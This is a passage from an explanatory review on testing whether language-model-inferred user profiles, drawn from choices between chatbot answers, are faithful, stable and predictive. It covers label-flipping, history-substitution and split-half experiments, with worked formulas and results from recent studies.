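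A person's authority is strongest for claims about their values and goals. Suppose the person in the running example always picks the short answer about the damp wall, but says, "I want to learn to do my own repairs." Their five choices don't disprove this, because they may have been tired or may regret taking the easy option. If they object to a profile that describes them as having no interest in learning, their objection is a good reason to change it, even if the original profile would have predicted their next choice better.

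This authority doesn't extend to every claim in the profile. The person can decide what they want a chatbot to help them achieve, but their word can't establish that this goal drove their past choices, as faithfulness requires. A developer could avoid confusing the two by recording what the person says they want in one part of the profile and the preferences their choices suggest in another. The person's endorsement would be enough to justify the first part, but the second would still need testing against choices.

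### When accepting a profile makes it true

Accepting a false description can also change what people do next. In a follow-up experiment that Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried the manipulated preference into later choices. In another experiment, researchers secretly reversed participants' answers to political questions, which shifted how the participants intended to vote.

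An older study by Valins and Ray, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, similarly found that false feedback about the body can change people's behaviour without changing what they say about themselves. People who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when a snake appeared, which implied that snakes didn't frighten them. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. When asked, however, they didn't report being less afraid.

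None of these studies used an inferred profile, but the same thing could happen with one. Suppose the person in the running example cares only about decisive advice, and the chatbot shows them Profile A, which describes them as valuing brevity. They accept it, start to think of themselves as someone who likes short answers, and choose short answers more often. The profile was false when the model wrote it, but it now predicts their choices and may have become faithful. Lee has proposed an experiment on this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, testing whether predictions attributed to AI change how people invest in a simulated game.

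Researchers could measure the effect by randomly deciding which users see their profile before they make new choices:

effect of seeing the profile = acc(profile, users who saw it) − acc(profile, users who did not).

A positive difference would mean that reading the profile had moved people's choices towards it. Accuracy among users who had not seen their profiles would then better measure what the model had inferred. The held-out choices in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark avoid this problem because the users made them all before the model wrote any profiles.

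## Experiments that alter or swap the choice history

People may not always be able to tell whether a profile gives their real reasons, but researchers can instead test the model that wrote it by changing the choices it is given. A profile that depends on a person's choices should change when those choices do, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the pairs. If a model describes someone as "pragmatic and direct" no matter which answers they picked, the description didn't come from their choices.

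These experiments differ in which step they test. Some alter the history and compare the written profiles. Others alter the profile and measure the effect on the output, which may be a prediction, a chatbot's answer or a judge's verdict. A third kind alters the history and measures the effect on the output, often with no written profile in between. Only the first kind, which is the rarest, directly tests how a model infers profiles.

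### What each alteration should do

The simplest alteration is to flip the labels, so the model sees the rejected answer marked as chosen. If researchers flip all five labels in the running example, the history shows a person who always picks the longer, less decisive answer in plain prose, and the profile should describe those preferences. Flipping one label should have much less effect, because the person still picks the short answer four times out of five. The model might only sound less certain.

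Some claims in a profile should stay the same when the user's recorded choices are reversed. For example, a user who asked about a damp wall did so whichever answer they preferred, so "has a home to maintain" can stay in the profile. "Values brevity" should not stay, because it was inferred from the answer they chose.

Researchers can also label each pair by coin toss. These labels reflect no preference, so the model should report no clear pattern. But by the earlier counting argument, about six of 200 irrelevant reasons will fit any five labels, so a model that searches for a reason will probably find one.

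Random labels also help show how much evidence a good fit provides. There are 2^5 = 32 ways to label five pairs, and a model could write a profile for each. If a judge who reads these profiles recovers all five labels in 24 of the 32 cases, a perfect fit to the person's real choices is weak evidence that the profile is faithful, because 75% of labellings produce one. Five pairs can't provide strong evidence even when few labellings fit perfectly. If the real labels and their exact reverse fit equally well, at least 2 of the 32 labellings (6%) fit as well as the real one. With ten pairs, that minimum falls to 2 in 1,024 (0.2%).

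Researchers can test a single claim by removing the pairs it is based on. Suppose a profile includes the claim that someone likes code examples, and only two of their ten pairs involve code. The claim should disappear when the profile is inferred without those two pairs. As a control, researchers should also try removing two other pairs instead, which should leave the claim in place. Without this control, the claim might have disappeared only because the history was shorter. In the running example, all five pairs support all three profiles, so removing pairs can't distinguish between the profiles.

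Other alterations should usually make no difference. Researchers can reorder the pairs, swap the left and right answers, or paraphrase the answers while keeping their length, decisiveness and layout. However, the order of choices matters if a person's tastes have changed, and a paraphrase may alter the tone that the person liked.

The most drastic test replaces the user's history with another person's. The profile should then describe that person and predict the original user's choices less accurately. Because the requests, answers and labels all change at once, this test can't show which of them the model was using.

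### Subtracting the change that happens anyway

Language models can write different profiles from the same history, so two profiles may differ even when researchers alter nothing. A sensitivity score should subtract this difference. Let d(p, q) be the share of all distinct claims in profiles p and q that appear in only one of them. It is 0 if the profiles make the same claims and 1 if they have none in common. Then

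sensitivity = average d(original, altered) − average d(original, repeat),

where "altered" is a profile from the altered history and "repeat" is another profile from the original history. The score should be high when researchers flip all the labels and close to zero when they reorder the pairs.

Suppose a model produces these profiles in the running example:

- Original: "A busy engineer who wants short, decisive answers."
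- Repeat: "A busy professional who wants short, decisive answers."
- All labels flipped: "A busy engineer who wants thorough, cautious answers."

The original and the repeat together contain five distinct claims, two of which appear in only one profile, so d = 2/5 = 0.40. The original and the flipped version together contain six distinct claims, four of which appear in only one profile, so d = 4/6 = 0.67. The sensitivity is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27. In practice, researchers would average over many runs.

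The score is low even though both preferences reversed, because half of the original profile didn't depend on the choices. "Busy" and "engineer" stayed in the profile after the flip, so they probably came from the requests or the model's assumptions. Checking each claim separately is therefore useful alongside an overall score.

Researchers also need to check that the profile changes in the direction the altered choices imply. A model that responds to flipped labels by writing "enjoys humour" has changed the profile, but the change doesn't reflect the flipped choices.

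### Why a rationalization can pass

A profile can change exactly as expected when the labels are flipped and still be wrong about the person. In the running example, flipping the labels would turn "values brevity" into "values detail", "wants decisive advice" into "wants caution", and "likes a clear layout" into "likes plain prose". Profiles A, B and C would all pass the test, even if the person cares only about decisive advice.

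A post-hoc rationalization should also pass a label-flipping test, because the model writes it to fit whatever labels it sees. The models in Balepur and colleagues' study, for example, could justify the rejected answer almost as well as the chosen one. Flipping labels is better at exposing profiles that ignore the choices, such as those that rest on a stereotype or describe what most users like.

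To distinguish Profiles A, B and C, researchers would have to change one feature at a time. They could rewrite the chosen lists as prose but keep them short and decisive. The model's new profile should then omit the claim about layout and keep the other two. This would show that the claim depended on the layout of the chosen answers, but not whether the person cared about layout. To learn that, researchers would have to show the person the rewritten answers and see which one they picked.

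### Direct tests of written profiles are rare

No published study appears to have flipped or randomized the labels in real users' full histories and compared the profiles a model then wrote. Balepur and colleagues came closest, but they reversed one pair at a time and described hypothetical users.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a reward model's predictions instead of a written profile. The researchers swap the chosen and rejected labels on some pairs in a longer user history, without changing the text of the answers, and check whether the model's prediction for a new pair reverses. The flip rate counts only cases that the model first predicted correctly, and a high rate means that the labels strongly influence the prediction. If the model's predictions also vary from run to run, this rate needs the same subtraction as the sensitivity score.

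Another approach is to change the choices gradually. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) personalizes a language model by merging several models, with weights inferred from feedback. The researchers shifted simulated feedback on stories from favoring literary fiction towards favoring genre fiction. As they did, a judge with fixed literary tastes preferred the merged model's stories less often, and a judge with fixed genre tastes generally preferred them more often. The output therefore followed the feedback, but again there was no written profile to examine.

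### Giving a model another shopper's history

Substitution experiments offer more evidence, though most of them also measure outputs. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from the records of a video and shopping platform. Each of its 5,648 cases includes a search, the products the shopper then viewed (14 on average), the one they bought and up to 60 days of earlier activity.

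For 500 of these cases, the researchers had models pick the product the shopper bought from among those the shopper had viewed. The models saw the search alone, the search with the shopper's own history, or the search with another user's history of the same length.

| History the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own | 83.1 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Another user's | 68.1 | 68.5 | 67.7 |
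| None | 70.8 | 69.1 | 68.3 |

*Share of comparisons in APeB in which the model picked the product that the shopper bought, in %.*

Yang and colleagues swapped in another user's history to check whether the models had simply memorized which products go with which searches. If they had, the choice of history should have made little difference. The shopper's own history added 10 to 12 percentage points, while another user's history was no better than none and, for GPT-5.2, slightly worse.

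The result shows that the models used information specific to the shopper, but this information may not have been about preferences. The researchers matched the substitute history for length but do not describe matching it for the kind of product. Someone who searches for face cream has probably looked at skincare before, while a randomly chosen user may have been looking at toys. The shopper's own history may also include earlier visits to the product they eventually bought. Substituting the history of someone who had shopped for similar products would be a stricter test.

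The benefit was also much smaller when models had to pick the purchase from all the products the shopper had viewed. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 24.2% of the time with the correct histories and 21.9% after the researchers shuffled them, apparently between users. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 22.7% and 20.5%. Without any history, the two models scored 22.2% and 21.2% on the full benchmark, so the correct history added only about two points.

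One part of the study comes close to testing a written profile. GPT-5.2 listed each shopper's preferences from their search and history, without seeing the products on offer. Adding this list raised accuracy at identifying the purchase from 67% to 81%. But when the list replaced the raw history in the harder task, accuracy rose by only one or two points for two models and barely changed for GPT-5.2. The researchers did not test a list written from another shopper's history, so it is unclear how much any sensible list would have helped.

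### Replacing records with similar ones from other people

A stranger's records can help a model by showing what a good answer looks like, such as how long a headline should be. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, tried to separate this general benefit from the benefit of information about the user. Their method, ENOUGH, selects a few records from a person's history to show a language model and stops when it predicts that adding more isn't worthwhile. They call the selection a "profile", but it consists of raw records, such as a film description and the tag the user gave it. The study therefore tests how history affects output without a written summary in between.

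Let ℓ(S) be the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to what the user actually wrote or chose, after reading the selected records S. A higher value means a better prediction. The value of a record d is the improvement it brings to the rest of the selection:

gain(d) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without d).

The researchers then replace d with a record m from another user and calculate the same quantity:

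gain(m) = ℓ(S with m in place of d) − ℓ(S without d).

They do this with three such records for each d. They match these on the task, content, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date, but ignore how the other user responded. A matched record might therefore describe a similar film to which somebody else gave a different tag. The record's specificity is

specificity(d) = max(0, gain(d)) − average of max(0, gain(m)).

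For example, suppose the user's own record raises the average log-probability by 0.03, while the three matched records change it by 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. The negative value counts as zero, so the average for the matched records is 0.01 and the specificity is 0.02. The score for the whole selection is the average over its records, or zero if the selection is no better than showing the model nothing.

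Liu and colleagues tested several replacements on six tasks, including tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines.

| What the model read | Gain over no records | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 | 100% |
| Replacement with a matched record from another user | 0.024 | 59% |
| The user's own records, with responses shuffled | 0.018 | 44% |
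| Replacement with a random record from another user | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole selection | 0.005 | 12% |

*Improvement in average log-probability per token in Liu and colleagues' study.*

A random replacement reduced the gain by 0.029, but a matched one reduced it by only 0.017. So about 40% of the loss from a random replacement occurred because the new record was less relevant, not because it belonged to someone else. The unmatched histories in APeB may similarly exaggerate how much the models learned about each shopper's tastes. The 59% that remained after a matched replacement isn't all a general benefit, because the researchers seem to have replaced one record at a time, so the rest of the selection still came from the user.

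Shuffling the responses is the closest of these tests to randomizing labels. The model still received the user's own records, but each response was paired with the wrong situation. The gain fell by more than half, so the model was using the connection between situations and responses, not just the user's general habits.

Output quality differed less. On an index that sets the user's own records at 100, a matched replacement scored 99.1 and another user's whole selection scored 98.0. Showing no records scored about 96 on a similar index elsewhere in the study. If the two indices are comparable, another user's records improved quality roughly half as much as the user's own.

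The matched comparison also excludes the 12.5% of records for which the researchers could not find three suitable matches. These may include the most unusual and personal records. The researchers describe their results as the effect of a replacement on the model, not as a causal claim about users.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the system ignored irrelevant changes. They began with one useful record, then made a near-duplicate available, then an irrelevant record. Quality hardly changed, from 99.3 to 99.2. When they added a relevant record with a conflicting response, quality fell to 98.5, and the share of outputs that were worse than with no history rose from 13% to 19%. The system reacted more to conflicting behaviour than to irrelevant material, as it should, but the reaction made its output worse.

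### Scrambling or replacing the profile

Researchers can also leave the history alone and alter the profile, to see whether a judge responds to the profile's content. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this with users of a Chinese AI assistant. The profiles cover feedback habits, age, device price, use of AI, life stage, region and education. They come from activity logs and account data, so the study doesn't test how well a model infers preferences from choices between answers.

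Several assistants answered the same requests with and without the user's profile, and a reward model compared the two answers. Without the profile, the reward model preferred the unpersonalized answer 62.5% of the time. Given the true profile, it did so 54.8% of the time, a shift of 7.7 percentage points towards the personalized answers. Scrambling the profile reduced the shift to about 3.3 points, so about 4.4 points, or 57% of the shift, depended on the profile being correct.

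The correct match accounted for 66% of the effect among users who often gave both positive and negative feedback, but only 34% among those who gave almost none.

Hong and colleagues also compared the reward model's verdicts with real preferences, because verdicts can shift without improving. For 800 pairs of answers, they inferred which one the user preferred from an explicit choice or a request for a new answer. Giving the reward model the profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. A placebo text with no meaningful content changed accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas reversing all seven characteristics changed it by 7.3. The reversal had its largest effect, 17.4 points, on pairs in which the better answer was the one that suited the user's preferred style. Changing the region had essentially no effect.

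The reward model clearly responded to the profile's content, but it may have misinterpreted some of it. A stricter test of whether it used technical proficiency correctly found no significant effect in 258 pairs.

Even a generic description can improve results. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate three kinds of economic game. Players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund in the first, bargain over chips in the second, and request amounts of money under varying bonus rules in the third. One language model wrote profiles from earlier players' behaviour, and another used the profiles to simulate new games. The researchers then compared the simulated results with those of new human players.

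One experiment tested profiles containing only the behavioural feature that had worked best in earlier games, such as how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. It compared them with two generic controls from a library of ready-made personas. The first control gave demographic details such as age, occupation and education. The second described skills, interests and career goals in a text exactly as long as the behavioural profile.

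| Game | Behavioural profile | Demographic description | Generic text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 0.112 | −0.004 | 0.020 |
| Bargaining | 0.180 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| Money requests | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

*Reduction in error compared with using no profile in Na and colleagues' study. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.*

The behavioural profiles clearly beat both controls in all three games. But the demographic description achieved about 30% of the behavioural profile's improvement in bargaining, and the generic text achieved about 21% in the money-request games. The 95% intervals for these two improvements exclude zero, while those for the other four control results include it. Comparing the behavioural profiles only with having no profile would therefore have overstated how much the behavioural evidence contributed.

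The controls described people from a different population, so the study can't separate the effect of whom a profile describes from the effect of what it contains. It also compares groups, not individuals. In the money-request games, the behavioural profiles improved the overall distribution of simulated requests, but within each set of payoff rules the requests were less accurate than those made without a profile. A profile can help a model reproduce how often people make certain choices without helping it predict in which situations they make them.

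### When the altered history describes no real person

The main objection to altering a choice history is that the result may not describe any real person. If a person chose accurate answers and researchers flip every label, the new history describes somebody who prefers mistakes. Flipping a few labels at random may produce contradictory tastes. A model could handle such a history badly and still write good profiles of real users. Low sensitivity to the change may also sometimes reflect justified caution, since under Bayes' rule a few strange choices should not overturn well-founded expectations about people.

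Reversing a user's choices can test the model's inference even if no person with the reversed choices exists. If every choice is reversed and the model still states the same preferences, those preferences can't depend much on the choices. This argument is most convincing when the reversed preferences are believable, such as preferring long answers to short ones, and researchers can limit their tests to such cases. *Using Context Is Not Enough* does this with a dataset in which explicit rules define users' preferences. It keeps an altered history only if at least one possible user fits it and every such user would prefer the opposite answer to the new request.

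Substituting a stranger's history avoids the objection, because the stranger is a real person, but it changes the requests and answers as well as the choices. A better design would have many people judge the same pairs of answers. Researchers could then swap two participants' choices, which would give the model a real person's history that differed from the original only in those choices. Chatbot Arena and PRISM are poorly suited to this because their participants wrote their own requests and mostly saw different answers.

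## Measuring whether a profile stays the same when inferred again

If a model reads the same choices twice and describes the person as "patient and thorough" the first time and "impatient and practical" the second, at least one of the profiles must be wrong. Researchers can tell this without knowing anything else about the person. Psychologists check questionnaires for a similar kind of consistency, which they call reliability. Results for profiles need careful interpretation, because two profiles can differ without either being wrong and can agree even when both are wrong.

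### Four reasons for a difference

Two profiles of one person can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, because different models wrote them, because they draw on different choices the person made, or because the person has changed. Researchers can test for each cause separately by subtracting the differences that would occur without it.

| Possible cause | Profiles to compare | Difference to subtract |
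|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Two runs of one model on the same history | None |
| Choice of model | Two models on the same history | Between repeat runs of each model |
| Which choices the model saw | One model on two halves of the history | Between repeat runs on the same half |
| Change in the person | One model on an early and a late history | Between random halves of the same size |

Developers can make repeat runs nearly identical by setting the model to always choose the most probable next word, but this hides the uncertainty without reducing it. In the running example, Profiles A (brevity), B (decisive advice) and C (clear layout) fit the user's choices equally well, and the setting would only make the model pick the same one every time.

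Researchers can split a history by putting the odd-numbered choices in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other, so that both halves cover the same period. In PRISM, all pairs from one conversation should stay in the same half. Otherwise both halves would contain parts of the same ranking, and the profiles would look more reliable than they are.

A half contains less evidence than the full history, so comparing halves underestimates the reliability of a full profile. If the profile yields a numerical score, such as how strongly it favours short answers, researchers can correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula:

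r_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half),

where r_half is the correlation between the two halves' scores across people. A correlation of 0.50 between halves implies a reliability of 0.67 for the full history. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies this method to scores computed from people's written answers. But the formula can't make up for a lack of data. The median Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark has seven pairs, which leaves three or four in each half.

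Researchers can avoid halving the history by using bootstrap samples. They draw n choices at random from the person's n choices, allowing repeats, have the model write a profile from them, and do this many times. With ten choices, a claim that rests on one of them loses all its support in about 35% of samples (0.9^10), while a claim that rests on two loses it in about 11% (0.8^10). Claims that keep disappearing therefore probably depend on very few choices. Like removing pairs, though, the bootstrap can't distinguish between Profiles A, B and C.

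Testing for change in the person requires early and late periods that do not overlap, unlike those in the Deezer study by Sguerra and colleagues.

### Comparing profiles by the choices they predict

All of these tests require measuring how much two profiles differ. One option is the share of claims that appear in only one of them, as in the sensitivity score described earlier. Someone then has to decide whether "concise" and "to the point" are the same claim. This measure also gives "busy" as much weight as "wants short answers", although only the second helps much in predicting which answer the person will choose.

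Another option is to compare profiles by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. But "prefers short answers to long ones" and "prefers long answers to short ones" can get a high similarity score because they share the same words and topic, even though they predict opposite choices.

It is safer to compare what the profiles predict. Researchers give both profiles to the same LLM judge, ask which answer each described person would prefer in a set of new pairs, and calculate

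agreement = pairs with the same forecast / all pairs.

Two profiles that differ only in wording should then agree on almost every pair of answers, and two with opposite preferences should often disagree. Researchers can use as many pairs as they like because the person doesn't need to have judged them. They can include pairs that separate similar profiles, such as the earlier pairs in which brevity and decisiveness favour different answers.

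The judge adds some variation of its own, so researchers should show it each pair in both orders and have it read the same profile twice to see how often its forecasts change when the profile doesn't.

### A stable profile can be empty

A profile can pass every test of stability and still contain nothing specific to the user. Suppose a model describes every user as someone who "likes clear, accurate answers". This profile will be the same in every run, for both halves of the history and at every date, and other models may well write it too.

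The remedy is to check whether two profiles of the same person are more alike than profiles of different people:

distinctiveness = average agreement within a person − average agreement between people.

In this example with invented numbers, a model writes two profiles for each of three users, one from each half of the user's history. A judge then uses each of the six profiles to forecast the same 20 choices.

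| | User 1, second half | User 2, second half | User 3, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1, first half | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| User 2, first half | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| User 3, first half | 70 | 75 | 80 |

*Invented example: share of forecasts on which two profiles agree, in %.*

Agreement averages 81.7% within a person and 74.2% between people, so distinctiveness is 7.5 percentage points. Most of that agreement would also have occurred with a stranger's profile. The model that says everyone loves clear, accurate answers would score 100% in every cell if the judge were perfectly consistent. It would look more stable than this model, but its distinctiveness would be zero.

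Researchers can also use a matching test. For each profile inferred from the first half of a user's data, they find the most similar profile inferred from a second half and check whether it belongs to the same user. In the example, the match is correct for Users 1 and 3 but not for User 2, whose first profile is more similar to User 3's second profile. Two out of three is better than the one in three expected from guessing, but three users are far too few to support a conclusion. With N users, guessing is right 1/N of the time, so the test is harder to pass by luck when the group is larger.

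*Back in Style* (2026), which measures how similar simulated customers' conversations are, shows why the comparison between people matters. For an "anxious inquirer" played by GPT-4o mini, the average similarity was 0.62 among that customer's own conversations and 0.47 with other customers'. For a "methodical researcher", the figures were 0.51 and 0.44. Much of the similarity came from the customer-service style that all the conversations shared.

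The result also depends on which other people researchers use for comparison. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) compares a user's own history with a random user's history, a similar history from another user, and a composite of other people's records that matches the user's on average. As in the substitution experiments, a similar user is the stricter comparison, because two profiles of the same gardener may resemble each other only in mentioning plants, which another gardener's profile would probably do too.

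Summaries of real people can be distinctive enough to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) split Reddit users' histories by date, had a language model summarize each part, and searched for the matching summary among 10,000 candidates. The correct one was among the 15 most similar for about 80% of users, compared with 0.15% by chance. But the summaries included demographic details, interests and incidental facts about people's lives, so a match shows that two summaries describe the same person without showing that they describe the person's preferences correctly. Matching users by their profiles' forecasts on a common set of answer pairs would reduce this problem, because a fact such as someone's home town rarely affects which answer they prefer.

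### How stable inferred profiles are

No published study appears to have measured the split-half or test-retest reliability of written profiles inferred from choices between chatbot answers. The nearest evidence comes from models that infer personality or emotional states.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had models read interviews about recent experiences and rate each person on five personality traits. They compared the ratings with questionnaires that 518 of the interviewees had completed in the same session. When GPT-4o mini rated the interviews three times, its ratings had intraclass correlations of 0.81 to 1.00. This statistic is close to 1 when scores vary much less between runs than between people.

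The ratings nevertheless correlated only weakly with how people described themselves. Across the models tested, the highest correlation with any of the questionnaire's ten statements was 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. GPT-4o mini's three runs agreed perfectly on conscientiousness, but the highest correlation between any model's ratings and self-ratings on that trait was only 0.25, from GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of the mismatch may be due to the questionnaire being very short or to people misjudging themselves.

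A high intraclass correlation means that the model consistently gave different people different scores. The scores must have depended on something about each person, perhaps how they talked, but apparently not much on the traits the model was meant to rate. This is a more serious problem than a profile that fits everyone. Checking that profiles differ between people can therefore rule out a generic profile, but it can't show that a profile is accurate.

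Other inferences are much less stable. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models assess callers' states from call-centre conversations, then tested whether each model repeated its scores and whether the models agreed with one another. Only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria. Some of the others became stable when averaged, so they are useful for studying groups of calls but not for adapting a chatbot to one caller.

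Run-to-run variation seems smaller when a model only has to act out a given description. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Differences between repeated conversations accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for 0.3% to 2.6%. These shares are small partly because the assigned levels were far apart. Inferring a profile from ambiguous choices leaves the model more room to vary.

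Developers can reduce random variation by combining several runs. In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026) generate three profiles from each person's history, pool their claims and merge the duplicates. In their preliminary tests, runs after the second or third added few new traits. A merged profile is less likely to miss a trait by chance, but it is based on no more evidence about the person than a single profile. If the model makes the same wrong inference in all three runs, the merged profile will still contain it.

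### How consistent people are

Even a perfect method would produce somewhat different profiles from two halves of a history if the person's choices were inconsistent. The same inconsistency limits how well any profile can predict new choices, so researchers need to know how often people give the same answer when asked a question again.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 US adults the same survey questions two weeks apart. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Simulations based on a two-hour interview and other survey answers correctly predicted 72.8% of the answers, or 92% of the participants' own rate. That ratio makes the simulations look better than they are, because always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The simulations closed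 about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and participants' own consistency ((72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%).

Simulations can be inaccurate even when people are consistent. In economic games played for real money, participants' choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, yet none of these simulations predicted the choices more closely than the average choice did. The models didn't infer the participants' stable tendencies well enough from the interviews and surveys.

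The ceiling depends on the questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports an average consistency of 82% across 17 tasks, but this figure includes partial credit for close numerical answers. People seem less consistent when they choose between AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a question they had once asked ChatGPT and compared two answers, only one of which drew on their personal information. Ten people repeated some of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

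A profile could predict more than 68% of such choices. Suppose someone picks the answer they generally prefer with probability p each time. They will make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 68% when p = 80%. A forecast that always named the preferred answer would then be right 80% of the time. Alternatively, the person might be perfectly consistent on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still repeat 68% of their choices, but no forecast could be right more than 68% of the time. The true ceiling lies somewhere between these figures if the person's preferences stay the same and the two choices are independent.

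Both limits are rough because they come from only ten people. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, and switching to that option the second time would count as an inconsistency. Remembering their first choice would make them look more consistent.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) contains a case where a model's predictions matched a group of respondents better than another group did. On a measure of how answers varied with ideology, two random halves of the respondents had a correlation of 0.35, while one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with a half. This was possible because each half contained random noise that the predictions did not.

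Repeating a choice doesn't show what the choice was about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings, but not of what the researcher meant by helpfulness. They also warn that people often answer without a real preference. If someone's choices are close to random, a profile that changes with every new sample may reflect them accurately, and it would be a mistake to settle on one version and state it confidently.

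### When staying the same is an error

A profile should change when the person does, but people also behave differently from one moment to the next. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within individuals, although that figure includes measurement error. Two profiles from different weeks may therefore differ because of the person's mood or situation.

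*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's preferences shifted around events they had planned. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated preferences they thought an upcoming event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may have been ordinary inconsistency. The estimate excludes cancelled events, but comparing them with the events that took place would have helped show how much the events themselves affected the ratings.

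They then tested whether models notice such changes, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories and imagery, but after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers a plan with clear steps. When she later asks for a boost of confidence before a debate, the model has to pick the best of five replies. One wrong reply tells a story, which she would have liked earlier.

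Across 4,245 questions, the best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. All 25 models showed this bias, but it was modest. Average accuracy was 25.1% for changed preferences and still only 27.9% for unchanged ones, so outdated preferences explain only a small part of the errors. The questions were unusually hard because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models had answered incorrectly without the history.

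A further experiment came closer to testing written profiles. For each of 200 changed preferences, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. The models either answered directly or were told to write notes about the user first, recording any changes, and then answer from the notes.

| What the model used | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 21.5 | 42.0 |
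| The relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

*Share of questions answered correctly, in %.*

Both models did worse with their notes than with the conversations and chose the outdated reply more often. Stating the change helped a great deal, so a large part of the difficulty was inferring the new preference from the event. Given the old preference and what the user had said about the event, a majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. But their task was much easier, because they saw only the relevant passages and knew which preference to consider.

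A test that compared only a model's early and late profiles of a person would count a failure to update as reliability. To detect this failure, researchers need held-out choices from both periods. If the person has changed and the model has updated the profile accordingly, the late profile should predict the late choices better than the early profile does, and the early profile should do better on the early choices. If the two profiles are the same but predict the late choices much less accurately than the early ones, the profile is probably out of date.

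## Testing whether the stated reasons predict new choices

A profile can stay the same from run to run and respond correctly to the choice history without helping to predict what the person will choose next. To test whether it does help, researchers have a judge forecast held-out choices with the person's own profile, with a foil profile and with no profile, then compare the accuracy of the forecasts.

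The judge has to be more accurate with the person's own profile than with either no profile or a stranger's profile, because either comparison alone can be misleading. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time with no profile, 64% with the person's own and 64% with a stranger's. The person's own profile adds four points, but a stranger's adds the same four, so none of the gain comes from information about this person. If the figures are instead 60%, 60% and 55%, the person's own profile beats the stranger's by five points only because the stranger's profile made the judge less accurate.

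As in the substitution experiments, a fair foil comes from someone who asks about similar things. Even such a foil can either help or hurt a model's performance. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* cites an experiment in which relevant records from other people helped models on two tasks and hurt them on four.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Developers often report only the judge's accuracy when it is given the person's own profile. This accuracy can be high even when the profile contributes nothing, because a judge can predict many choices without knowing who made them.

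*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The benchmark differs from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, despite the similar name. It starts from 2,830 questions on a question-and-answer site, each with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Nobody chose between the two answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can identify the one that fits the asker's stated needs.

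Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without seeing any information about the user. Most of the other models scored between 60% and 75%. With the user's list, Gemini's accuracy rose to 98% to 99%. If a developer reports 75% accuracy with profiles on this benchmark, the profiles might therefore not have improved accuracy at all.

Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to an overlap between personal needs and general good advice. In their example, a user with a problem at work wanted help communicating with a supervisor. Most people would think an answer that included this help was better than one that discussed only technical matters.

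The intended answers also differed from the others in quality and style. Human raters gave the intended answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.7. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" picked the intended one 61% to 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so style alone could account for a good part of the models' success, although the classifier had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark. Ma and colleagues, however, consider the classifier's accuracy low enough to rule out reliance on style.

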